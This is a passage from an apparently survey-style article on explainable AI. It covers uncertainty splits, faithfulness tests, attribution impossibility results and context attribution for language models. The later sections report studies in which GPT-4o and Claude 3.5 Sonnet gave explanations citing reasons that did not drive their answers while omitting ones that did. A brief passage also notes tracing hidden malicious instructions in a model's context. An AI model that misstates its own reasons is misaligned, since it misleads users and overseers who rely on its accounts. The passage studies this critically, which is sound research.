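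Wimmer and colleagues also object to the split itself. Suppose the members' predictions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which people often treat as complete ignorance. The split gives 0.72 bits of noise and only 0.28 bits of disagreement. That is much less disagreement than the 0.71 bits for patient B, even though patient B's ensemble had narrowed the answer to two values. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that whenever a model lacks knowledge, we must expect its estimate of the noise to be unreliable too. An explanation could therefore attribute uncertainty to noise when more data would resolve it.

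*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when outcomes are noisy. It splits variance instead of entropy, and says this avoids the faults Wimmer and colleagues found. Splitting variance doesn't help much in this example, since disagreement makes up only a third of the variance under complete ignorance but 81% for patient B.

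High epistemic uncertainty also makes ordinary explanations less reliable. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added meaningless factors to several datasets and retrained the models. SHAP attributed a larger share of the prediction to these factors in cases with high epistemic uncertainty than in cases with low. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) recommends withholding attributions and counterfactuals when epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks training. This seems sensible, but it would still allow explanations of the 59% predicted by the ten naive Bayes models, because their predictions all agree.

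## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines *faithfulness* as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. If a naive Bayes model counts the clerk's duplicate X-ray twice, a faithful explanation shows the double counting, even though the model is wrong about the patient.

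Faithfulness is easy to confuse with other good qualities. An explanation is *plausible* if it matches what the reader expects, *stable* if it changes little when the case changes little, and *simple* if it names few factors. Listing the X-ray once would look more plausible to a doctor than listing it twice, but it would hide the double counting. An explanation that always names smoking and nothing else is simple and perfectly stable, whatever the model does. A language model's written account of its own reasons can also be plausible without being faithful. Nor does more faithfulness always help the reader, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*

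### Deleting factors and putting them back

A *deletion* test removes factors one after another, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the prediction should fall quickly. An *insertion* test starts with an empty record and adds the factors in the same order, so the prediction should rise quickly. For the breathless smoker, we can compare a ranking that puts the X-ray first, then smoking and breathlessness, with the reverse ranking:

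| Findings deleted or inserted | Deletion, X-ray first | Deletion, breathlessness first | Insertion, X-ray first | Insertion, breathlessness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 24.4% | 1.16% | 1.16% |
| One | 6.7% | 12.9% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Two | 2.5% | 5.0% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| All three | 1.16% | 1.16% | 24.4% | 24.4% |

The ranking with the X-ray first does better on both tests. But the tests check only the order of the factors, so they would give the same result if every score in the explanation were ten times too large.

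*Infidelity* also checks the sizes of the attributions. It changes the case in many ways, uses the attributions to predict how far the output will move each time, and averages the squared errors. The X-ray's Shapley value of 10.1 points predicts that the output will fall by 10.1 points when we remove the X-ray, but it falls by 17.7. On the log-odds scale, the weights of evidence predict every fall exactly. The Shapley values therefore score worse, even though they are calculated correctly.

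Two further tests apply to explanations that only name a set of factors. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the prediction when we remove the named factors, and *sufficiency* is the fall when we keep only those. For a good explanation, the first fall should be large and the second small. Suppose the triage model returns 30% for anyone with a positive X-ray or CT scan and 1% for everyone else, and adds 5 points for smokers. A smoker whose X-ray and CT scan are both positive gets 35%.

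| Explanation | Prediction without the named factor | Prediction with only the named factor |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 35% | 30% |
| Smoking | 30% | 6% |

Smoking is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because the CT scan makes up for the missing X-ray, but the X-ray is far better by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this usually happens because each test checks a different claim, not because of measurement error. A single test can't check both that the prediction depends on a factor and that the factor is enough for the prediction.

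### Records the model has never seen

Deletion tests, too, can create impossible records. Suppose a neural network learned from records in which every X-ray result appears twice. It gives the breathless smoker 24.4% if both entries are positive and 0.9% if both are negative. The two entries never disagreed in training, and the network happens to return 70% when they do.

The X-ray makes a large difference for every real patient like this one, so an explanation could reasonably rank the two entries first. But the deletion test changes the first entry to negative, which creates a contradictory record that no hospital would produce. The network's prediction rises from 24.4% to 70% on that record, and under the test this rise counts against the explanation.

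Treating the two entries as one factor, or drawing values that fit the rest of the record, would avoid the contradiction. Two further remedies involve training:

- Blank out fields at random during the original training, so that the model learns to handle gaps. This helps only if the tester controls the training.
- Remove the factor from all the data, train the model again and see how much accuracy it loses.

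Researchers call the last remedy *remove and retrain*. It avoids strange records, but it tests a different model from the one that made the prediction. If we delete the clerk's second entry from all the records and retrain naive Bayes, the new model loses no information. The second entry would then seem not to matter, although the original model counted it in full. Retraining is also often impossible, because people have to explain models they can't open, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

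Without retraining, the choice of what replaces the removed factors can decide the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to this choice. Results from a single replacement may therefore reflect that replacement as much as the quality of the explanations.

### Models with known workings

*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of explanation methods, notes that most metrics give only a rough indication of how methods compare, because nobody knows the true attributions. One solution is to build a model whose workings are known. The comparison of estimated weights of evidence with naive Bayes's true ones and the check of factor arguments against exact network calculations were both tests of this kind.

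A weaker test uses artificial data instead of a model built by hand. Researchers decide which factors determine the outcome, train a model on the data and check whether the explanation picks out those factors. The test assumes that an accurate model uses those factors, but Baer and colleagues point out that it might not. For example, a model trained on duplicate X-rays could use either copy and be equally accurate.

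Even someone who knows the model completely may not be able to determine one right score for a factor, because the score also depends on what the prediction is compared with. It is safer to check something that doesn't depend on the comparison, such as whether a method gives a nonzero score to a factor the model never uses.

Another check is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied such *sanity checks* to methods that highlight the important parts of an image. According to *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023), the checks showed that some of these methods depended on neither the model's parameters nor its training data. People could not reliably notice this by looking at the highlighted images.

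A method that fails this check can't be explaining the model, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method does. A faithful attribution with all its signs reversed would still change whenever the model did, yet it would be wrong every time.

### Why a stable explanation can be false

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested whether explanations by weight of evidence are more stable than those from LIME and SHAP. For a case x₀ with explanation E(x₀), they measured

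L(x₀) = the largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖ for cases x close to x₀.

The ratio divides how far the scores move by how far the case moves. The researchers took very high values to mean that an explanation was too sensitive and very low ones to mean that it was unresponsive, so they compared the methods by how close their ratios came to 1. They trained a naive Bayes classifier with normally distributed factors on each of several standard datasets, searched for the nearby case that changed the explanation most, and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. On all but one dataset, the ratio for weight of evidence was on average at least as close to 1 as the ratios for LIME and SHAP.

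This result seems weaker than it looks, because L depends on the units. Expressing the same weights in decibans instead of natural logarithms would make every L 4.3 times as large without changing the explanations. LIME and SHAP scores describe changes in probability, so their L values aren't directly comparable with those for log-odds. The test also used only naive Bayes, which suits weight of evidence particularly well.

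How stable an explanation should be depends on the model. Suppose a model's predicted risk jumps from 1% to 30% when a patient's oxygen level falls below 92%. A faithful explanation must change sharply between 92.1% and 91.9%. A smoother explanation would be more stable, but it would hide how close the patient is to the jump.

Stability can also mean that an explanation stays the same when someone retrains the model, and this can conflict with faithfulness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when factors are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. In the example of the clerk's duplicate entries, two equally accurate models could each use a different copy. A faithful ranking would then have to put a different copy first for each model, while a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. The only way to satisfy both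 requirements is to declare a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete.

### Descriptive accuracy

Albini and colleagues wanted a requirement that researchers could check exactly for probabilistic classifiers. They call it *descriptive accuracy* and define three forms:

- *Naive*: for every factor in the explanation, at least one other value of that factor would change the probability of the predicted outcome, with everything else fixed.
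- *Dialectical*: if the explanation lists a factor as a reason for the outcome, every other value of the factor would lower the outcome's probability. If it lists the factor as a reason against, every other value would raise it.
- *Structural*: if the explanation shows links between variables, each link must exist in the model's own structure.

The dialectical form implies the naive one. Albini and colleagues motivate these rules with the example of a patient who learns that a high blood-test value contributed to a prediction of disease. The patient works to lower the value, then finds that lowering it made no difference to the prediction.

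LIME and SHAP don't guarantee any of the three forms. The table shows the average share of reasons that broke each rule, over 100 cases per dataset:

| Dataset and classifier | Method | Naive | Dialectical | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, naive Bayes | SHAP | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| German credit, naive Bayes | LIME | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Insurance, chained Bayesian classifiers | SHAP | 0% | 79% | 67% |
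| Insurance, chained Bayesian classifiers | LIME | 60% | 93% | 89% |
| LendingClub, chained decision trees | SHAP | 16% | 94% | 100% |
| LendingClub, chained decision trees | LIME | 73% | 99% | 100% |

The dialectical failures on German credit probably come from factors with several possible values. In naive Bayes, a positive SHAP value means that a factor's actual value favours the outcome more than the average value does. The dialectical rule requires the actual value to favour the outcome more than every alternative does. For example, medium savings could be stronger evidence of repayment than average but weaker evidence than large savings.

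The structural failures seem less serious. Chained classifiers predict intermediate variables and use them to predict the final outcome, while ordinary SHAP and LIME connect the inputs directly to the outcome, so their explanations leave out steps but aren't necessarily false. Albini and colleagues also applied both methods one step at a time along the model's structure. This removed the structural failures by design, but 42% of the reasons from SHAP on the insurance data still broke the dialectical rule.

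Their own method, DARX, keeps only the links in the model's structure that pass the dialectical test. Its running time grows linearly with the total number of values the variables can have. DARX satisfies all three rules by construction, but an empty explanation would too, because the rules apply only to the reasons an explanation includes. They also rule out some reasonable explanations. For example, an explanation that names both of the triage patient's positive tests fails even the naive rule, because neither test matters alone.

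Albini and colleagues ran a user test to see whether people read signed reasons the way the dialectical rule assumes. They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 40 who passed attention checks. Each participant answered six questions about a classifier that recommended a control mode for a shuttle based on factors such as wind strength. Participants saw a diagram of reasons, then a second diagram with one more positive or negative reason, and said how they expected the probability to change.

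Most answers matched the rule, so people expected positive reasons to raise the probability and negative ones to lower it. Participants who answered more consistently were more likely to agree with the rule. The diagrams, though, used green arrows with a plus sign and red arrows with a minus sign, which made the expected answer fairly obvious. The test supports the claim that a wrong sign would mislead readers, but it doesn't show that people could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.

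### Methods that disagree

Data scientists often face the question of faithfulness when two tools explain the same prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one explanation method and 21 often saw methods disagree. Most didn't mind if the scores differed in size, but they did mind if the methods chose different top factors, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

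The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top k factors that two explanations have in common. Some measures also require the shared factors to have the same rank or sign, while others compare the order of all the factors. For the breathless smoker with a negative X-ray, weight of evidence ranks the X-ray first, then smoking and breathlessness, while Shapley values put smoking first and the X-ray last. With k = 2, the feature agreement is one half. The signs all agree, but the rank correlation is −0.5. Neither explanation contains an error, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either method is unfaithful.

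Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple cases. The methods agreed somewhat more on which factors were in the top five, but there were only seven factors, so two random lists would share 71% of their top five on average. On news articles, where each word is a factor, fewer than 10% of the top words usually had the same rank under two methods. On images, agreement depended on the size of the factors. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on large patches, while two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

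In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more. That could spare users some confusion, but two methods can also agree because they share a fault, such as sampling impossible records.

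### Can the metrics settle it?

When explanations disagree, choosing the one with the best faithfulness score works only if the metrics agree. *DocXEval* (2026) tested whether they do for models that classify documents or answer questions about them. Sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and a metric that averages the fall in the prediction as factors are removed were among those that ranked explanation methods similarly. Another metric correlated moderately with these, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with the other faithfulness metrics.

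The metrics in the first group agree, but they all remove parts of the input. If the model behaves oddly when parts are missing, the metrics can all be wrong despite agreeing.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each method's explanations into a predictor and measures how well that predictor reproduces the model's outputs on new cases. The paper compares this metric with five established ones. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, its rank correlation averaged 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity. When all the results were pooled, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.12. The separate comparisons matter more to someone choosing a method for one model, but each ranked only four methods.

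The same paper measures how well *any* sum of separate contributions could reproduce the model. A low score for an explanation can mean that it is poor or that the model's factors interact too much for separate contributions to describe. Most metrics don't distinguish between these cases, and few have a clear threshold for a good explanation, as the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) recommends that researchers state each metric's assumptions and, when metrics give conflicting results, which property they prioritize and why.

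### When attributions do no better than guessing

Even a correctly calculated attribution may not contain the answer to a user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A *complete* method meets the efficiency requirement for Shapley values, so its scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If a model is a sum of functions that each use one factor, a *linear* method scores each factor using only that factor's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the case.

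The problem arises even in a model with one factor. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from income alone, and the prediction is 60% for an applicant who earns $40,000 and 50% for the average applicant. Any complete method must give income a score of +10 points, whether the prediction rises to 62% at $42,000 or falls to 58%. The applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether a higher income would help.

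Suppose the lender changes only its predictions for people who earn more than $100,000, and this raises the average to 70%. The applicant's score becomes −10, although the predictions for people with similar incomes haven't changed.

The theorem concerns a user who sees a factor's score and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the case, such as rising or falling. *Sensitivity* is the chance of correctly recognizing one behaviour, and *specificity* is the chance of correctly recognizing the other, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

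sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin also reaches 1. The proof generalizes the income example by adjusting the model far from the case until two models with opposite local behaviour get the same score.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The factor can vary continuously around the case, and the reference distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof could be extended to factors with many separate values.
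2. The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bent-line functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

The yes-or-no findings in the Cancer network don't meet the first assumption, and linear models don't meet the second. The theorem also wouldn't apply to the question of direction if a lender forced its predictions to rise with income, because that would rule out the model whose predictions fall.

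The guarantee is about the worst case, so real models could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they used attributions to judge whether raising a factor would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the factor. They checked these judgments against the model's actual behavior by varying each factor by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

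SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME and methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. The questions favour local methods, since SHAP compares a case with the whole reference distribution and isn't designed to describe small changes. The failure still matters in practice because people use SHAP to decide which factor to change.

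### Choosing a test for a stated question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a factor affects the output nearby, we can try n random values of the factor and answer "yes" if any of them changes the output by more than ε. This never gives a false alarm. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, and we search up to a distance δ, the chance of finding a real effect is at least

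1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough to find a real effect at least 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when factors can act together, and a similar guarantee for ten factors takes about 20,000. But for a single question about a single factor, the direct approach takes few queries, and the answer needs no interpretation.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that uses Shapley values to choose the reasons given for refusing a loan. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 equally, so credit history and card use get 2 each, while late payments get 3 and recent applications get 2.5. A notice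 with two reasons therefore names late payments and recent applications.

The notice gives the right reasons if it should report the largest shares of responsibility. But correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the factors the notice lists. If the lender had recorded the card use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

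Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice, but like other one-at-a-time tests, it fails when either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either factor. The lender has to decide whether the notice should divide responsibility among the factors or identify useful corrections before anyone can test whether its reasons are faithful to the model.

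## Can a language model's answer be traced to parts of its input?

A language model also computes probabilities, so people can ask which factors raised the probability of its answer. The factors are pieces of the input text, such as sentences in a patient's notes or web pages that a search tool retrieved. A reader might want to check a doubtful claim against the sentence that led to it, or find the web page that led to a false one.

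### The probability of an answer

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × ...

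Suppose a hospital gives a model a patient's notes, and the model answers "Refer urgently". If the model gave "Refer" a probability of 0.95 and then "urgently" a probability of 0.80, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.76. Long answers have tiny probabilities, even when the model is fairly sure of every word. With 100 tokens at 0.9 each, the product is about 1 in 38,000. Researchers therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives a log-probability of −10.5 in this case.

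One way to explain an answer is to keep its wording fixed, change the prompt and compute the answer's log-probability again. This takes one run of the model and generates no new text. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the log-probability by 0.69, the sentence had doubled the probability of the answer. The same calculation works for a single claim within a longer answer if we treat everything before the claim as part of the prompt.

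One weakness of the calculation is that it measures the probability of exact words. If removing a sentence makes the model more likely to write "Urgent referral" instead, the probability of "Refer urgently" falls, even though the advice is the same.

### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish sentences that support an answer from sentences that caused it. The two can differ, because a model may misread a sentence and draw a false claim from it. ContextCite looks for causes, in these steps:

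1. Split the context (the text supplied with the question) into sentences.
2. Keep a random subset, with a one-half chance for each sentence.
3. Run the model on the shortened context and compute the probability of the original answer.
4. Convert this probability to log-odds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 32 to 256 times.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, and use its coefficients as the sentences' scores.

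This is a linear approximation like LIME's, but it gives no extra weight to variants close to the original. The fit uses the lasso, which sets small coefficients to zero. That suits the task because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets the method use fewer runs than there are sentences. In one published example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Here is an invented illustration. The notes contain three sentences: the patient has smoked for 30 years, the X-ray shows a shadow on the lung, and the patient came by bus. With so few sentences, we can try every subset:

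| Sentences kept | Probability of "Refer urgently" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | −2.94 |
| Smoking | 12% | −1.99 |
| X-ray | 50% | 0.00 |
| Bus | 5% | −2.94 |
| Smoking and X-ray | 75% | 1.10 |
| Smoking and bus | 13% | −1.90 |
| X-ray and bus | 52% | 0.08 |
| All three | 76% | 1.15 |

When every subset appears once, a sentence's coefficient is the average log-odds when the sentence is included minus the average when it is left out. This gives 3.03 for the X-ray, 1.04 for smoking and 0.06 for the bus. A lasso penalty that shrinks each coefficient by 0.1 reduces the first two to 2.93 and 0.94 and sets the bus's to zero, which removes it from the explanation.

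Suppose the third sentence instead repeats that there is a shadow on the lung, and that one mention of the shadow has the same effect as two. If the notes mention smoking, the probability is 75% with the shadow and 12% without it. If they don't mention smoking, it is 50% with the shadow and 5% without it. As with the clerk's duplicate entries, removing one sentence at a time gives both mentions a score of zero. ContextCite gives each mention 1.51 before the penalty, because a mention affects the probability only when the other is missing, which is the case in half of the subsets. But it wrongly predicts that removing one mention from the full notes would lower the log-odds by 1.51.

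In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which answered questions about documents and summarized news articles. They measured how far the log-probability fell when they removed the top-ranked sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. They also hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in more than 95% of cases.

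### Lower costs and better fits

Removing one sentence at a time, or *leave-one-out*, takes one run per sentence plus one for the full text. For a large model and a long document, this can cost far more than generating the answer did. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts:

- Reuse the computation for the text before the removed sentence, which halves the work.
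- Remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered.
- Use a smaller model from the same family to estimate the scores.

Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and attribution then takes about a thirtieth as long as generating the answer. They don't fix the problem with duplicates. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, removing either one alone changes little, so the search may discard both.

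*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that does most of its computation in a single training stage. AT2 learns to use attention weights, which the model computes anyway, to predict the effects of removing parts of the input. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but each later attribution takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 is about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model to every answer. After about 2,000 answers, it would take less total computation than ContextCite at 32 runs per answer.

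The method that needs more computation is sometimes a little more accurate. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence through long conversations between users and AI agents, using either attention weights or ContextCite, which needs 64 runs per call. On one benchmark, ContextCite recovered the links between parts of the conversation better for two of the four models, scoring 55.3 against 52.3 and 54.0 against 50.0. These gains seem small for so many extra runs.

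Other successors address the linear model's failure with duplicates. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear model with boosted decision trees, which can represent two sentences when either one can substitute for the other. Across four tasks with text and images, the trees reproduced the models' outputs about 20% more faithfully than a sparse linear fit. ProxySPEX needs many more runs of the model than ContextCite. By the formula in its experiments, a text of 100 sentences needs between about 1,300 and 5,300 runs, although the earlier method SPEX needed about 20,000. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) also avoids the linear fit, by comparing the model's whole distribution of responses with and without each sentence. It still removes sentences one at a time, so it would probably miss a duplicated fact.

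Most of these methods come with no guarantee of accuracy. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of runs for leave-one-out need not grow with the length of the prompt. To estimate every score to within an error proportional to ε with high probability, their algorithm needs a number of runs proportional to

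√log(1/ε) / ε.

They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. Halving the permitted error therefore slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it also calculates derivatives.

The guarantee requires *stability*, which roughly means that the joint effects of fading out many tokens at once shrink quickly as the number of tokens grows. Liaw and colleagues checked this on one prompt with 12 passages and a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the passage containing the answer directly and estimated the rest. The results were consistent with stability, but one short prompt isn't enough to show that stability holds for long documents, where the method would save the most.

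### What replaces a missing word

A text usually remains readable when we delete a sentence, but deleting one word can leave a phrase that the model would rarely have met in training. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replace the token instead, and average over every token in the vocabulary. They weight each replacement by the probability that the language model itself gives it in that position, given the rest of the prompt. The token's score is

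log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with this token averaged out) ].

These are conditional draws, as in the dispute about explanations that are true to the data. For tables of patients or borrowers, someone has to estimate the conditional distribution separately, but a language model already provides one. The calculation still takes a lot of computing because it requires the probability of the answer for every possible replacement.

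A part of the input has a negative score when typical replacements for it would have made the answer more likely. In one prompt, a text about a space probe began with the label "Passage", and Llama-3.2-1B gave a rambling reply to a question about the launch date. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model gave a high probability to a token that would have turned the label towards "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the reply became more coherent. They tested eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters, on only seven prompts, so the method's value for larger models is uncertain.

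### When the model already knows the answer

A language model can also answer from what it learned in training. If a passage repeats information from the training data, removing the passage may not change the answer. The passage then gets a low score even if it fully supports the answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from documents they had further trained the model on and three from documents they had held back. They compared ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM (which searches long contexts) and TokenShapley (which uses Shapley values).

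The rankings changed considerably after the extra training. Their overlap with the earlier rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. No method's scores predicted which passages came from the training documents noticeably better than chance.

Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a failure because, in their view, a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. A low score for such a passage is misleading if it is used to decide which passage a reader should check, but it is correct as a measure of whether the passage affected this answer, once the model can answer without it.

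Their results also show that passages can be enough to produce a gain in accuracy without being necessary for all of it. Before the extra training, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest for the model Qwen3-32B produced the same gain as all six. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, because the other three could partly replace them.

On standard question-answering and summarization data, they measured how well each method's scores predicted the effects of random removals. These are the rank correlations for Llama 3 8B:

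| Method | Wikipedia questions | Multi-document questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

ContextCite learns from random removals, so the measure favours it. Its high correlations show that it predicts the effects of removals well, but it may still be unable to distinguish answers drawn from the context from those drawn from the model's memory.

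Looking at single words helps show whether a model used the context or its memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compares the probability of the disputed token with and without the context. On average, this signal ranked a case where the model used the context above one where it used memory 79% of the time. Methods that score whole passages, including leave-one-out, did so 59% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

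### Comparing stated reasons with real effects

It is easier to ask the model what influenced its answer, but the reply can be plausible without being faithful. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test the match like this:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the ages or genders of two job candidates.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
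3. The researchers put both versions to the tested model many times and record how the answers shift.
4. They count how often the model's explanations give that concept as a reason.
5. They compare the shifts with the counts across all the concepts.

If p is the probability of an answer to the original question and p′ its probability after the change, the size of the shift is

Σ p′ log(p′ / p),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. When a concept has several alternative values, they average the shifts.

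In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the candidates' genders were swapped and nothing else changed, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. From these percentages, the shift is 0.42. The model's explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

The main tests used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version. The score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them, so 1 is the best possible. The table also gives 90% credible intervals:

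| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, has the highest scores, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. All three are well out of date, so the individual failures are more informative than the scores.

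One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations always mentioned what the men were doing. Changing what they were doing had almost no effect on its answers (0.03). Changing their wealth had a large effect (0.64), but the explanations never mentioned wealth. When the question was rewritten to leave out their wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Training against biased answers had probably made it cautious when the question mentioned wealth, but in its explanations it attributed its answer to the question's ambiguity.

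One medical question was about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect, 0.32, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

Another approach is to ask a model for an edit to its input that would reverse its answer, then make the edit and check whether the answer reverses. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ran such self-consistency checks and found that the result depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. In September 2026, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reported that larger models produced more faithful edits. One style of prompt led to smaller edits that agreed better with people's reasons but were less likely to change the answer,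 so a developer who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen the less faithful prompt.

### What the tests can miss

These tests can expose a reason that an explanation leaves out, without access to the model's internals. But changing one concept at a time fails when several cues would each have been enough, like the positive X-ray and CT scan in the triage model. Changing either one alone would have no effect, so an explanation that cited them would count as unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail with correlated concepts and suggest changing several together, which could require many more rewritten questions.

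The correlation can also be high when the explanations are misleading. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the explanations cite them 80%, 85% and 90% of the time. The correlation is perfect, even though the explanations cite a concept with no effect 80% of the time. Errors by the second model add uncertainty, because a rewrite that accidentally changes something else can make the wrong concept look influential.

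Language models' answers also vary from one run to the next, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against judging faithfulness from a single response. It adds that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. The explained answer may then differ from the one the model would have given without the request, so we learn little about the second by testing the first.

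## Do people understand explanations given as evidence and probability?

An explanation can describe the model accurately and still mislead the reader. A doctor might read that the positive X-ray makes cancer much more likely and conclude that the breathless smoker probably has cancer, although the network gives a probability of only 24.4%. The doctor could still find the explanation clear, so researchers who asked only about clarity would miss the mistake. To find it, they would have to ask a question with a right answer, such as whether the patient is more likely than not to have cancer.

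Most researchers who have tested explanations of Bayesian networks on people collected ratings and comments, which measure opinion. Two groups also marked answers as right or wrong. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested 124 people on four versions of an interface in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners as they used weights of evidence.

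### What doctors, engineers and the public thought

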